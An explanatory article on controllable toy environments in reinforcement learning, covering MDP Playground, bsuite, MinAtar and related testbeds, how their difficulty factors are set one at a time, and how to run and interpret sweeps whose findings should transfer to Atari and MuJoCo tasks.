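# Controllable toy environments in reinforcement learning: isolating an agent's inductive biases and testing whether the findings hold on complex tasks

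## What a toy environment can show about a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Researchers commonly compare such programs on standard suites of fairly hard tasks, chiefly old Atari 2600 video games and simulated robots that run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A controllable toy environment is a much smaller, artificial task, with perhaps eight situations, that runs in seconds on a laptop. The experimenter knows everything about it and can increase its difficulties, such as delayed rewards or noise, one at a time. Researchers build these environments to find out which built-in assumptions a learning program needs. Since the goal is a program that can handle harder tasks, a finding from a toy environment is of little use unless it also holds on those tasks.

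### States, returns and Q-values

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action according to a rule called its policy, and gets back a reward (a single number) and a new observation. This repeats until the episode ends, for example because the game is over, the robot has fallen, or the agent has reached a step limit.

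Researchers usually model the interaction between an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states and actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function. Many authors add a distribution over starting states, a set of terminal states that end the episode, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" refers to the model's main assumption, that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction.

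Agents often cannot see the state itself. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets an observation that may be noisy or incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many different places, each perhaps calling for a different action. In principle the agent can keep a belief state, which is a probability for every state it might be in, given all it has seen and done. A belief state is enough for an optimal policy, but computing it is infeasible for most tasks, so in practice agents use the last few observations. An agent's information state is whatever description of the situation it actually uses. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) introduces a toy testbed with separately adjustable difficulties and stresses that many of them arise because the information state omits history the agent needs.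 For example, when a reward arrives four steps late, the latest observation may hold no trace of the action that earned it.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which gives about 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

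The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible ever after:

Q*(s, a) = max over policies of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | state s, action a]

An agent that knew these numbers would only have to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which several of the agents below are based on, estimates them through small corrections. If action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This correction applies to the state and action the agent has recorded for that step. As Rajan and colleagues point out, if the reward came from an action four steps earlier, part of the credit goes to an action that had nothing to do with it.

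An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rated highest, it might never find a better one. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε (epsilon). This relies on random actions doing little harm, an assumption that a toy task can expose. Rajan and colleagues took several agents from bsuite, another collection of small test tasks, and made rewards rarer. Only the DQN agent, the only one that used ε-greedy exploration, got worse. They attribute this to a fixed share of its random moves leading to terminal states, which ended the episode early.

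### The agents in these experiments

The seven agents that recur in this literature are all model-free, meaning they do not try to learn how the environment works and use that to plan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which estimate values and derive a policy from them, and policy optimization, which adjusts the policy directly. Actor-critic agents combine the two, using an "actor" that holds the policy and a "critic" that estimates values to guide it.

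| Agent | What it does | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | A neural network estimates the Q-value of every action, training on a store of past steps | Discrete |
| Rainbow | DQN with six later improvements combined, among them noisy network weights for exploration | Discrete |
| A3C | Actor-critic in which several copies play in parallel and update shared weights | Either |
| PPO | Actor-critic that limits how far one update can move the policy | Either |
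| DDPG | The critic learns Q-values and the actor learns to output the one action the critic rates highest | Continuous |
| TD3 | DDPG with two critics, trusting the lower estimate, and less frequent actor updates | Continuous |
| SAC | Actor-critic that earns a bonus for keeping its policy random | Continuous |

The last column matters for the design of toy tasks. A joystick has a few positions, and DQN can score each one. A motor torque can take any value in a range, and *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that no agent can list the Q-values of infinitely many actions. A testbed that covers both kinds of agent therefore needs tasks with discrete actions and tasks with continuous ones.

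### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is an assumption built into an agent's architecture, learning rule or exploration method that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues write in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a stronger bias can speed up learning when it suits the problem, while a weaker one may work on more problems without modification. They add that biases take effort, in the form of domain knowledge or tuning, and that this effort often goes unreported.

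Convolution is the textbook example of an inductive bias. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image, so it can recognize a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. This assumes that an object's identity does not depend on its position, which suits a screenshot but means little for a list of joint angles. When Hessel and colleagues moved their agent from Atari to robot control, they removed the convolutions because the new observations had no spatial structure.

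An agent's memory builds in an assumption about how much of the past matters. One frame of a game like Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the standard fix is to give the agent its last four frames, which assumes that nothing older matters. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) found that changing the number of stacked or skipped frames had a large effect on DQN's scores, and concludes that the Atari suite is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A recurrent network assumes less, because it learns what to carry forward from step to step. On Atari, Hessel and colleagues found that a recurrent agent given raw colour pixels beat one with the usual four-frame input. However, their comparison also changed the resolution, the colour and the network, so the improvement cannot be attributed to memory alone.

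The discount factor often acts as an inductive bias about the agent's horizon, although it looks like part of the problem definition. Hessel and colleagues tested it first on a chain of nine states. The agent starts in the middle. Each step left gives a reward of −1, each step right gives a reward that increases slightly the further right the agent gets, and reaching the right-hand end gives a bonus of 9. They ran 20 copies of a simple actor-critic agent for 5,000 steps at each setting. Learning went best with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse on either side, even though the agents were scored without discounting. The effect was more severe on 57 Atari games, where the agent that learned from undiscounted returns did very poorly overall. When the researchers let the agent adjust its own discount factor, its horizon grew to almost a thousand steps or more in games such as Robotank and shrank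 during training in others, whereas the best settings on the chain correspond to between two and ten steps. The chain therefore showed that the horizon matters and that undiscounted learning can go badly, but it would have been no use for choosing a discount factor for Robotank.

### Why an Atari score is hard to explain

This is hard to learn from Atari games directly because each game mixes many difficulties in unknown amounts. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must carry out a specific sequence of actions before any reward appears, while in Space Invaders the reward for a shot comes well after the shot. DQN far outplays people at some games but does very badly at Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers cannot tell from that low score whether the cause is the long sequence, the rarity of reward or something about the images, and the game gives them no way to vary these separately.

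Luck can also distort an agent's scores. Qbert has a bug that lets an agent score extremely high, and HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task in which a two-legged figure learns to run, has one that allows infinite speed. An agent that finds one of these bugs by chance looks highly capable. In the Atari game Breakout, a legitimate strategy has a similar effect on scores: the agent tunnels through the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. A few lucky runs can substantially change an average over five seeds.

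Results can also depend on software settings. Some Atari games give the player several lives, and the experimenter can decide whether losing one ends the episode. Castro shows that this option can change DQN's results a great deal. It is off by default in the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium, but on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. He also compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the games, and their ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset. Two careful groups could therefore run "DQN on Atari" and honestly report different results.

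More runs would at least reduce the effect of luck, but they can take a lot of computation. One DQN run on an Atari game took Rajan and colleagues 4 CPU days and 64 GB of memory, while a 20,000-step DQN run on their toy task took about 35 seconds on average on one laptop core. A single Atari run therefore uses as much processor time as nearly ten thousand toy runs. Part of the gap arises because their Atari experiments lasted 10 million steps, 500 times as many as the toy runs. If the four-day run was that long, each Atari step took only about twenty times as much processor time as a toy step. Their study of delayed reward used five levels of delay with 100 seeds at each, and those 500 runs took about five hours on the laptop. The same number of Atari runs would take about 2,000 CPU days, and for Atari they used five seeds per setting.

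### Sensitivity, remedy and transfer

Runs in a toy environment take little compute, which makes it easy to produce results and to overstate them. It helps to separate three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest conclusion a toy environment can support is that an agent is sensitive to a factor, such as delay or noise, meaning that its performance falls as the factor increases. Varying only that factor, with enough random seeds at each setting, will establish this.

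A stronger claim is that a particular inductive bias helps the agent cope with that factor. Testing this requires running the same sweep with and without the component that provides the bias. The component should also help more as the difficulty grows. If it raises scores by the same amount at every level, including zero, it may be a good component, but the experiment gives no reason to connect it with delay or noise in particular.

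The strongest claim is that the finding transfers to a complex benchmark. Either of the weaker claims can transfer without the other. For example, noise may hurt an agent on Atari just as it did on the toy task, while the fix that worked on the toy task has no effect.

Hessel and colleagues tested how the size of rewards affects learning by multiplying every reward in a nine-state chain by a constant. The plain agent's performance fell quickly once the constant was much below or above 1. They then added PopArt, a method that tracks the mean and spread of the returns and learns in normalised units, and the agent coped across several orders of magnitude. Both findings held on Atari, where reward sizes differ widely between games. The agent without any rescaling again did very poorly, and PopArt again helped a lot. But the traditional fix, clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, beat PopArt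 in aggregate on Atari. They suspect that clipping also leads the agent to pursue frequent rewards instead of large ones, which is a good strategy in many Atari games. The chain experiment could not show this effect because it was built to isolate the scale of rewards.

Rajan and colleagues changed their view of how much to expect from toy tasks. An early preprint of *MDP Playground* called it a "design and debug" testbed and hoped it would help identify the inductive biases that new agents need, such as convolution for images. The 2023 journal version says "analysis and debug" and describes toy tasks as a complement to complex ones, useful for high-level insights but unsuited to choosing final settings for Atari. The later wording seems to better match what such tasks can deliver. However, Rajan and colleagues defend the long-term value of toy tasks, pointing out that Q-learning and its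 successor Double Q-learning were both first demonstrated on small problems, years before anyone could show that they worked on large ones.

### Where the method came from

Reinforcement learning has used small tasks since the field began. Luo and colleagues describe early ones such as GridWorld and CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) as "toy problems" for checking that an algorithm converges as theory predicts. Varying such tasks systematically caught on later, out of a concern about cheating, or at least what looks like cheating.

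In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) described a problem they called method overfitting, in which researchers tune an algorithm to one task until its score is a poor guide to its performance on any other. Their extreme example uses Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The best policy has been known for years, so a "learning algorithm" that follows it from the first episode would get the top score although it cannot learn. They proposed testing algorithms on a generalized domain, which is a set of related tasks with a probability distribution over them. Each run draws a new task from the distribution, and the algorithm's score is its average over the runs. Several of them helped to organise the 2008 RL Competition, for which they designed this approach partly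 to stop entrants from submitting hard-coded solutions. Their follow-up, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, argued that reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to this kind of overfitting.

Averaging over a distribution shows whether a method is robust, but not what makes it fail. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) investigated the causes of failure in *Characterizing reinforcement learning methods through parameterized learning problems*, published in a special issue on empirical evaluation edited by Whiteson and Michael Littman. Their task is a small square grid on which the agent can move only north or east, collecting rewards until it reaches an edge. Five numbers control the task: the size of the grid, the randomness of the moves, how far the agent's observed cell can be from its true cell, and two settings for the agent's own representation,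 which determine how finely it can distinguish cells and how widely it generalises from one cell to its neighbours. The experimenter varies some of these and holds the rest fixed. Because the grid is small, the experimenter can compute the optimal policy and therefore knows the maximum score.

Those two representation settings are adjustable inductive biases, and they determined the result of the main comparison. Sarsa, a value-based method related to Q-learning, learned faster than CMA-ES, which searches directly over policies, and also reached better final performance when the representation was expressive enough. When the representation was severely deficient, CMA-ES was far more robust. Neither algorithm is better in general, and a single benchmark score would have favored one of them largely because of how the benchmark happened to be designed.

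Kalyanakrishnan and Stone offered their results as "starting points for further empirical investigation", because the freedom to design a synthetic task also limits what it implies about practice. Like their work, *MDP Playground* changes one factor at a time and holds the rest fixed. It also adds wrappers, pieces of code that put some of the same difficulties into existing Atari and MuJoCo tasks, so an experimenter can increase the delay in both the toy environment and Qbert and compare the effects.

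## Building a task whose difficulties can be set one at a time

MDP Playground builds each toy task from a list of settings. The default task has eight states, eight actions and episodes of at most 100 steps. It is small enough that the experimenter can know every rule and usually work out the best possible score by hand.

### States, actions and transitions

The experimenter first chooses the number of actions and the diameter, which is the most steps ever needed to get from one state to another. Multiplying the two gives the number of states, so eight actions and a diameter of 1 give eight states. The states are labeled 0 to 7, but the order is arbitrary, so state 3 is no closer to state 4 than to state 7.

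By default, a quarter of the states are terminal. The generator always picks the last states, here 6 and 7, according to MDP Playground's code reference page, *mdp_playground.envs.rl_toy_env.RLToyEnv*. This doesn't affect the task because the state labels are arbitrary. Each episode starts in one of the other six states, all equally likely.

The generator then sets the transitions by randomly assigning each of a state's eight actions a different one of the eight possible next states. Action 5 might lead from state 0 to state 2, but from state 1 to state 7, where the episode ends. Every state is therefore one action away from every other state, and one action leads back to the same state. Rajan and colleagues wanted this regularity so that the task would have no "lucky" region that rewards an agent for stumbling into it. They rejected an ordinary grid because cells at its edges behave differently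 from cells in the middle.

To make the diameter larger, the generator splits the states into groups arranged in a cycle, and every action leads from one group to the next. For example, six states in three groups of two give a diameter of 3, because going from one state to the other in its group takes a full circuit of three steps.

Even occasional random actions end most episodes early, because two of the eight actions available in any state lead to a terminal state. An agent that always acts at random lasts only four steps on average. An agent that knows the task perfectly but takes a random action one time in ten completes all 100 steps in only about 8% of its episodes.

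### Which sequences earn a reward

Rewards in the discrete task depend on the order in which the agent visits states. The experimenter chooses a sequence length n, and the generator considers every sequence of n different non-terminal states. With S states, of which T are terminal, there are

(S − T)! / (S − T − n)!

such sequences when the diameter is 1. Eight states with two terminal leave six, so sequences of length 3 number 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. The reward density is the fraction of these that earn a reward. At the default of 0.25, the generator picks 30 of the 120 at random, and an agent that passes through one of them, say 4, then 0, then 2, receives a reward of 1.

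For sequences of length 1, there are only six candidates. A quarter of six is 1.5, which the generator rounds down to one, so a single state earns the reward in this simplest version of the task. The best policy is to choose the action that leads to that state at every step, even when the agent is already there. This earns 100 over a full episode.

Longer sequences can overlap. If 4, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 5 both earn rewards, an agent that visits 4, 0, 2, 5 completes two sequences in four steps. Finding the best chain of overlapping sequences is hard, so the experimenter would not know the maximum possible reward. To avoid this, the environment by default gives rewards only on steps divisible by n. For n = 3, the maximum total is 33, one reward for every three steps.

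### Delay, noise, irrelevant features and images

With these pieces in place, the experimenter can add other difficulties. Each has a default value that switches it off.

A reward delay of d makes every reward arrive d steps after the agent has earned it. Transition noise sends the agent, with a set probability, to a random state other than the one its action would have led to. Reward noise adds a random number to the reward at every step, including steps where the reward would otherwise be zero. The number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the experimenter sets.

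Irrelevant features add a second, independent set of states and actions to the task. The agent sees and must act in both sets, but only the original one affects its reward. If each set has eight states and eight actions, the agent faces 64 combined states and 64 combined actions, so a table of Q-values grows from 64 entries to 4,096 even though the useful part of the task has not changed.

Image observations replace the state's label with a picture. State 0 appears as a triangle, state 1 as a square and so on up to a ten-sided polygon for state 7, drawn in grey on a 100 × 100 pixel image. The experimenter can randomly shift, resize, rotate or flip the polygon each time. The transitions and rewards stay the same, so any change in performance comes from having to recognise the state in the image.

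MDP Playground is still under development. Its *Releases* (2026) lists version 1.0.0, from April 2026, which moved the software to the current Gymnasium library and renamed many internal functions. Code that calls those functions may need changes.

### Why delay and sequences call for memory

Suppose that state 3 is the only rewarding state and that rewards arrive four steps late. An agent that visits state 3 and then moves through states 5, 1, 0 and 2 receives its reward as it enters state 2. If it enters state 2 without having been in state 3 four steps earlier, it gets nothing. If the agent's information state is just "2", the reward looks random, although the task contains no randomness. If the agent keeps its last five observations, the reward becomes fully predictable.

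In general, the reward depends on the sequence of n states that ended d steps ago, so the agent has to look back over its last n + d states. With sequences of length 3 and a delay of 4, that is seven states. The environment keeps a slightly longer record, which the experimenter can use to check whether an agent with a memory has recovered the right history.

Keeping more history increases the number of possible inputs to the agent. A single observation with eight possible values has eight possibilities, while five such observations can occur in 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The number grows in the same way in a related problem, where observations are delayed instead of rewards. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction, which combines the last state the agent saw with every action it has taken since. With eight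 states, eight actions and a four-step delay, this also gives 8 × 8⁴ = 32,768 combinations.

Delay and sequence length both hide history, but with different consequences. Under a pure delay, the agent does not need memory to act well. Heading for state 3 is always the best choice, because rewards from earlier moves will arrive whatever the agent does next, provided the episode continues. Memory would help the agent learn this, since it otherwise credits a late reward to the wrong move. Once the agent has settled in state 3, this problem mostly disappears, because it is taking the same action it took four steps ago.

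With sequences, the agent may need memory to choose the right action. If 0, 1, 2 and 3, 1, 4 are both rewardable, the right move from state 1 depends on whether the agent came from 0 or from 3. Because of the rule about payout steps, an agent without memory might also loop through 0, 1, 2 for the whole episode, completing the sequence every three steps, and earn nothing. This happens if each completion falls one step after a payout step and no other order of those three states earns a reward.

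*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction in theory. In its model, rewards arrive in a lump at the end of an interval of several steps. If the lump is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps, an optimal policy needs only the current state. Even then, standard value learning can fail. In one constructed case, an agent that already has the optimal policy learns values that lead it away from that policy. If the lump can depend on the sequence of steps in any way, then in some tasks an optimal policy must remember what happened earlier in the interval. A low score on a delayed-reward task therefore does not by itself show that the solution requires memory.

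### Moving a point to a target

DDPG, TD3 and SAC need continuous actions, so MDP Playground has a second kind of task in which the agent moves a point to a target. In the experiments of Rajan and colleagues, the point moves on a square that extends from −10 to 10 in each direction, starts at a random position, and has to reach the centre within 100 steps. In the simplest version, the action sets the point's velocity:

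new position = old position + (action / inertia) × time unit

The experimenter can also make the action set the acceleration, which means the agent has to learn to brake.

The reward at each step is how much closer the point has moved to the target. These rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so an agent that wanders before arriving gets the same undiscounted total as one that goes straight there. To measure how well an agent steers, an experimenter therefore also needs to record the length of the episode. A sparse version gives a reward only on arrival.

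This task has three factors that the discrete one lacks. The time unit is how long each action lasts. A shorter unit gives the agent finer control but requires more decisions to cover the same distance. The action range limits how large an action can be, and the target radius, 0.05 by default, sets how close the point must get to count as arriving. The range and radius together determine how likely the agent is to hit the target by luck. When the point is near the target and each component of the action can take any value from −1 to 1, a random action lands inside the radius about once in 500 tries. Cutting the range to a quarter raises the chance to about one in 32, but the point then needs four times as many steps to cross the square.

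This task also has noise and delay. Irrelevant features are extra coordinates that the agent can see and move along but that do not count toward the distance. The experimenter cannot set the sequence length, because the number of moves needed depends on where the point starts and how well the agent steers.

### Generating the optimal policy first

The best policy is obvious when the task is to move a point to a target, but it is usually unknown in more complicated continuous tasks. When an agent's score levels off in one of those tasks, a researcher cannot tell whether the agent has mastered the task or is stuck. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by generating the optimal policy first and then rewarding the agent for matching it.

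Every component of the state and of the action is a number between 0 and 1. By default there are eight state components and four action components. The next state is

s′ = ψ(s + aW + b)

where W is a table of random weights that spreads each action component over the state components, and b is a random constant. The function ψ, a triangle wave, folds the result back into the range from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, falls back to 0 as the input reaches 1, and then repeats. For a single component with a state of 0.3, a weighted action of 0.4 and a constant of 0.2, the sum is 0.9, and the new state is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues chose this function because, for any fixed action, states that are evenly spread before a step remain evenly spread after it. A more familiar squashing function such as the sigmoid could push most states into a corner, leaving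 the agent with only a small part of the task to learn.

The optimal policy is a neural network with random weights. It is designed to spread its actions roughly evenly over their range, so no constant action comes close to matching them everywhere. Adding layers makes the policy more complex and therefore harder to learn.

To compute the reward, the environment compares the agent's action with the optimal one. The similarity r is 1 minus the average absolute error over the action components, and the reward is

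max(0, 4(r − 0.75))

If the agent's action is off by 0.1 on average, r is 0.9 and the reward is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. A perfect action earns 1, so the regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the one the agent got, is 0.4 on that step. An average error of 0.25 or more earns zero reward.

The number 0.75 comes from a strategy that answers 0.5 for every component in every state. Because the optimal actions are evenly spread, this strategy is off by 0.25 on average. It still earns a positive return, although Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it would earn 0. The formula gives zero reward, not negative reward, on steps where the error exceeds 0.25, so nothing offsets the reward from steps with smaller errors. With four evenly spread, independent action components, the strategy earns about 0.12 per step, or 12 out of a possible 100 over an episode. With one component, it earns 25 per episode.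 An experimenter who varies the number of action components should measure this baseline at each level.

A bigger limitation is that the default task cannot test whether an agent looks far enough ahead. Every state offers the same maximum reward of 1, and a poor action does not reduce the rewards available later. An agent with a discount factor of zero, which considers only the next reward, could therefore find the optimal policy. The default task is still useful for studying how well an agent learns a complicated rule in many dimensions.

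Some optional settings do create longer-term consequences. One ends the episode if the reward for a step falls below a threshold. Another withholds rewards and delivers the accumulated sum every k steps. Pleiss and colleagues include the elapsed time and the undelivered sum in the agent's observation, so the task stays Markov and the agent can tell how good its last action was from the change in that sum. MDP Playground also delays rewards but gives the agent no such information, so an agent could handle delayed rewards well in one testbed and badly in the other without the results contradicting each other.

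### Diagnostic tests, small games and a solved game

Other groups have accepted less control so that their tasks have a clearer purpose or more closely resemble real games. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2020) presents bsuite, a collection of small tasks that each test one capability. To be included, an experiment should target a key issue, leave out distractions, challenge agents beyond the normal range, come in a range of sizes, and take less than 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. Each experiment also fixes the number of episodes and the analysis, which removes some of the freedom that makes Atari results hard to compare.

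In bsuite's memory test, each episode lasts N steps. The agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 on the first step and has to repeat it on the last. The reward comes immediately after the only action that matters, so an agent that fails probably has a problem with memory, not with delayed reward. Osband and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 100. DQN, which had no memory, learned nothing beyond length 1, where the first step is also the last. A recurrent actor-critic agent did well up to length 30 and was no better than chance after that. Its training method passed corrections back through only 30 steps, so the test revealed an assumption built into the learning rule.

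Their exploration test, deep sea, is an N × N grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Each move right has a penalty of 0.01/N, and the agent gets the reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. A random agent succeeds with probability 1 in 2^N, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Increasing N makes the task predictably harder, but it changes several things at once, including the number of states, the episode length and the rarity of the reward.

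*MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) instead starts with real games. It rebuilds Seaquest, Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders on a 10 × 10 grid, with a separate layer for each type of object, so the agent does not have to learn from pixels what a ball or a brick looks like. Moving objects leave a trail or have a layer for their direction, which makes their motion visible in a single frame. Most rewards are 0 or 1, there is only one life, and the game repeats the agent's previous action 10% of the time to prevent the agent from memorising a fixed series of moves.

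Young and Tian point out that researchers who use Atari games have less opportunity to invent a task that happens to suit their method, because someone else designed the games. MinAtar shares this advantage because it is based on existing games, but it gives experimenters little separate control over each difficulty. They can switch off the gradual increase in difficulty in three of the games, but cannot delay the rewards in Breakout without adding code. Four of the five games still hide some information from the agent, such as when an enemy will next move. MinAtar is therefore better for checking whether an idea works in a game than for finding out which difficulty made it fail.

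Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, found a game that mathematicians had already solved. An attacker tries to move at least one piece up to level K of a board. On each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, the defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. If the defender chose at random, a piece at level i would have a chance of 1 in 2^(K−i) of reaching the top. Adding up these chances gives the potential of the position:

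φ = Σ nᵢ · 2^−(K−i)

where nᵢ is the number of pieces at level i. If the potential is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying whichever set has the higher potential.

For example, if K = 3 and there are five pieces at level 0 and one at level 1, the potential is 5/8 + 1/4 = 0.875, so the defender can win. If the attacker puts the level-1 piece and two others in one set (potential 0.5) and the remaining three in the other (potential 0.375), the defender destroys the first set. The remaining three pieces move up to level 1, which doubles their potential to 0.75, still below 1. Destroying the set with the higher potential always leaves at most half the total, so the potential stays below 1 after it doubles.

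The experimenter can set the number of levels and the starting potential, which determines how much room the defender has for error. Because the right move is known in every position, the experimenter can also identify each mistake. Raghu and colleagues found that a network trained by reinforcement learning made more mistakes than one trained to copy correct moves, yet it won more often because it made fewer fatal ones. In the default version of the Synthetic Monitoring Environments, a mistake affects only its own step, so this difference could not appear.

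| Testbed | What the experimenter can set | Is the best play known? | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP Playground | Many factors, including delay, noise and sequence length | Usually, by calculation | Discrete or continuous |
| Synthetic Monitoring Environments | Number of state and action components, complexity of the optimal policy, reward timing and thresholds | Yes, in every state | Continuous |
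| bsuite | The size of tasks such as deep sea | Yes, in the two tasks above | Discrete |
| MinAtar | Whether difficulty increases during play, in three games | No | Discrete |
| Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer games | Starting potential and number of levels | Yes, in every position | Discrete |

### Checking that the factors are independent

Rajan and colleagues left out broad abilities such as credit assignment and generalisation because no single setting controls them. But even changing a simple setting can alter other parts of the task, and an experimenter should look for these side effects before training any agents. The most useful check is to work out the best possible score at every level of the factor. It also helps to find a random agent's score and to check whether episode length, the number of states or the frequency of reward has changed.

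Reward delay fails the first check because it lowers the highest score an agent can reach. In a 100-step episode with a delay of 8, the rewards earned in the last eight steps arrive too late to count, so even a perfect agent scores 92. Without a correction, scores would fall as the delay grew, even for an agent that had no trouble with delay. Rajan and colleagues multiply scores by 100/(100 − d), where d is the delay, which brings the perfect agent back to 100.

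However, that correction is exact only for episodes that run their full length. Consider an agent that goes to the rewarding state on every step but ends up in a terminal state just after its 20th reward-earning move. With no delay it would have collected 20. With a delay of 8 it collects at most 13, which the correction raises to about 14. Its score is around 30% lower even though the delay did not change its behaviour. Repeating the sweep without terminal states would help show how much this matters. There would then be eight non-terminal states, and a density of 0.25 would make two of them rewarding, so the experimenter would need to halve the density to keep the task otherwise the same.

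Transition noise has a larger side effect, again because of the terminal states. Under the published rules, a noisy transition is equally likely to lead to any of the seven wrong states, two of which end the episode. With 2% noise, a perfect agent would have about 44% of its episodes cut short, and its average score would be about 75 instead of 100. Without terminal states, it would score 98. Most of the drop at this noise level would therefore come from episodes ending early, which the correction for delay does not address.

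Sequence length changes how often an agent finds a reward by chance, even when the density stays at 0.25. With length 1, a random move reaches the rewarding state one time in eight. With length 3, 30 of the 8³ = 512 possible sequences of three moves earn a reward, so a random agent succeeds about 6% of the time for every three steps. This rate is below 0.25 because the density counts only sequences that avoid terminal states and repetitions, and a random agent also produces many that don't.

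In the continuous task, a small time unit can put the target out of reach. With a time unit of 0.05 and the default action range, the point can move at most 5 units in each direction over 100 steps. Only about a quarter of the starting positions are that close to the centre, so a low average score would be weak evidence of poor learning.

The Synthetic Monitoring Environments pass the first check, because matching the optimal policy earns the full return at every setting. But two of their settings interfere. One changes any reward at or below a minimum to zero, and the other ends the episode when the reward falls below a survival threshold. Suppose the minimum is 0.5 and the survival threshold is 0.1. An action that would have earned 0.4 now earns zero, which is below 0.1, so the episode ends. Raising the minimum can therefore make survival harder even when the survival threshold stays the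 same. Adding levels to the Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer games makes them longer, feedback rarer and the number of possible positions much larger, so a drop in performance could come from any of these changes.

Two settings that pass all these checks can still interact in their effect on an agent. In the continuous task, the maximum distance the point can move in one step is the action range multiplied by the time unit. Doubling one and halving the other leaves that distance unchanged, so the best value for either depends on the other.

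## Running the sweep and reading the results

A sweep is a set of training runs in which one factor takes several levels and everything else stays the same. Rajan and colleagues, for example, swept delay over five levels, including 0, 2, 4 and 8 steps, with 100 seeds at each. The trend is how the score changes from one level to the next. It depends on the agent and the factor, but some choices the experimenter makes before the first run can also create a trend or hide one.

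### Levels and tuning

The levels should start where the factor has no effect and end where the agent fails or nearly fails. If they stop too early, the trend is flat and the agent looks robust. If the first non-zero level already makes the agent fail, the experimenter learns that the factor matters but not how quickly performance falls. Doubling the level each time covers a wide range with few levels, and a pilot with a few seeds is usually enough to find the range.

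*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives similar advice for hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. If the best score falls at the end of the range, the range was probably too narrow. If the score jumps between two neighbouring values, the experimenter should test more values in between. This advice applies directly to factors such as the time unit, which has its best value somewhere in the middle.

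The experimenter also needs to state how the agent's hyperparameters are chosen. Rajan and colleagues tuned by hand on the default task, with every added difficulty switched off and three runs per combination, and kept the library's defaults in some cases to save computation. They did not retune for harder levels, so their sweeps measure how well one fixed configuration performs as the difficulty increases. An agent tuned for immediate rewards may do badly with delayed ones only because its learning rate no longer suits the task. To measure how well the algorithm itself can perform, an experimenter would have to retune it at every level, trying the same number of combinations each time. Tuning only on the default task also favours the score on that task, which makes any decline look somewhat steeper.

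One of their tuning problems involved the hyperparameter that sets how often DQN refreshes the older copy of its network, which it uses to compute learning targets. With a value of 80, training was erratic and larger networks did not perform well. With 800, scores rose, the runs agreed better with each other, and larger networks performed well. Anyone who had studied network size only at the lower value would have wrongly concluded that larger networks don't perform well.

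Picking the best of many combinations also inflates its score, because the top score is partly due to luck. Patterson and colleagues estimate, from 1,000 repeats of a tuning experiment with DQN on Mountain Car, that about 96% of such experiments overstate the winner's average performance. The usual remedy is to run the winner again with fresh seeds and report only those runs. The new score is unbiased, but another combination may still be better, which is a real risk with three runs each.

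Using one version of the software throughout is also worthwhile. Rajan and colleagues ran their discrete toy tasks on version 0.7.3 of the Ray library and their continuous ones on 0.9.0. When they tried some of the discrete agents on the newer version with the same hyperparameters, the results differed.

### Training length and the choice of score

Every level should get the same number of training steps. Fixing the number of episodes would give struggling agents less experience, because their episodes end sooner. On the default task, 200 episodes amount to 20,000 steps for a perfect agent but about 800 for one that acts at random.

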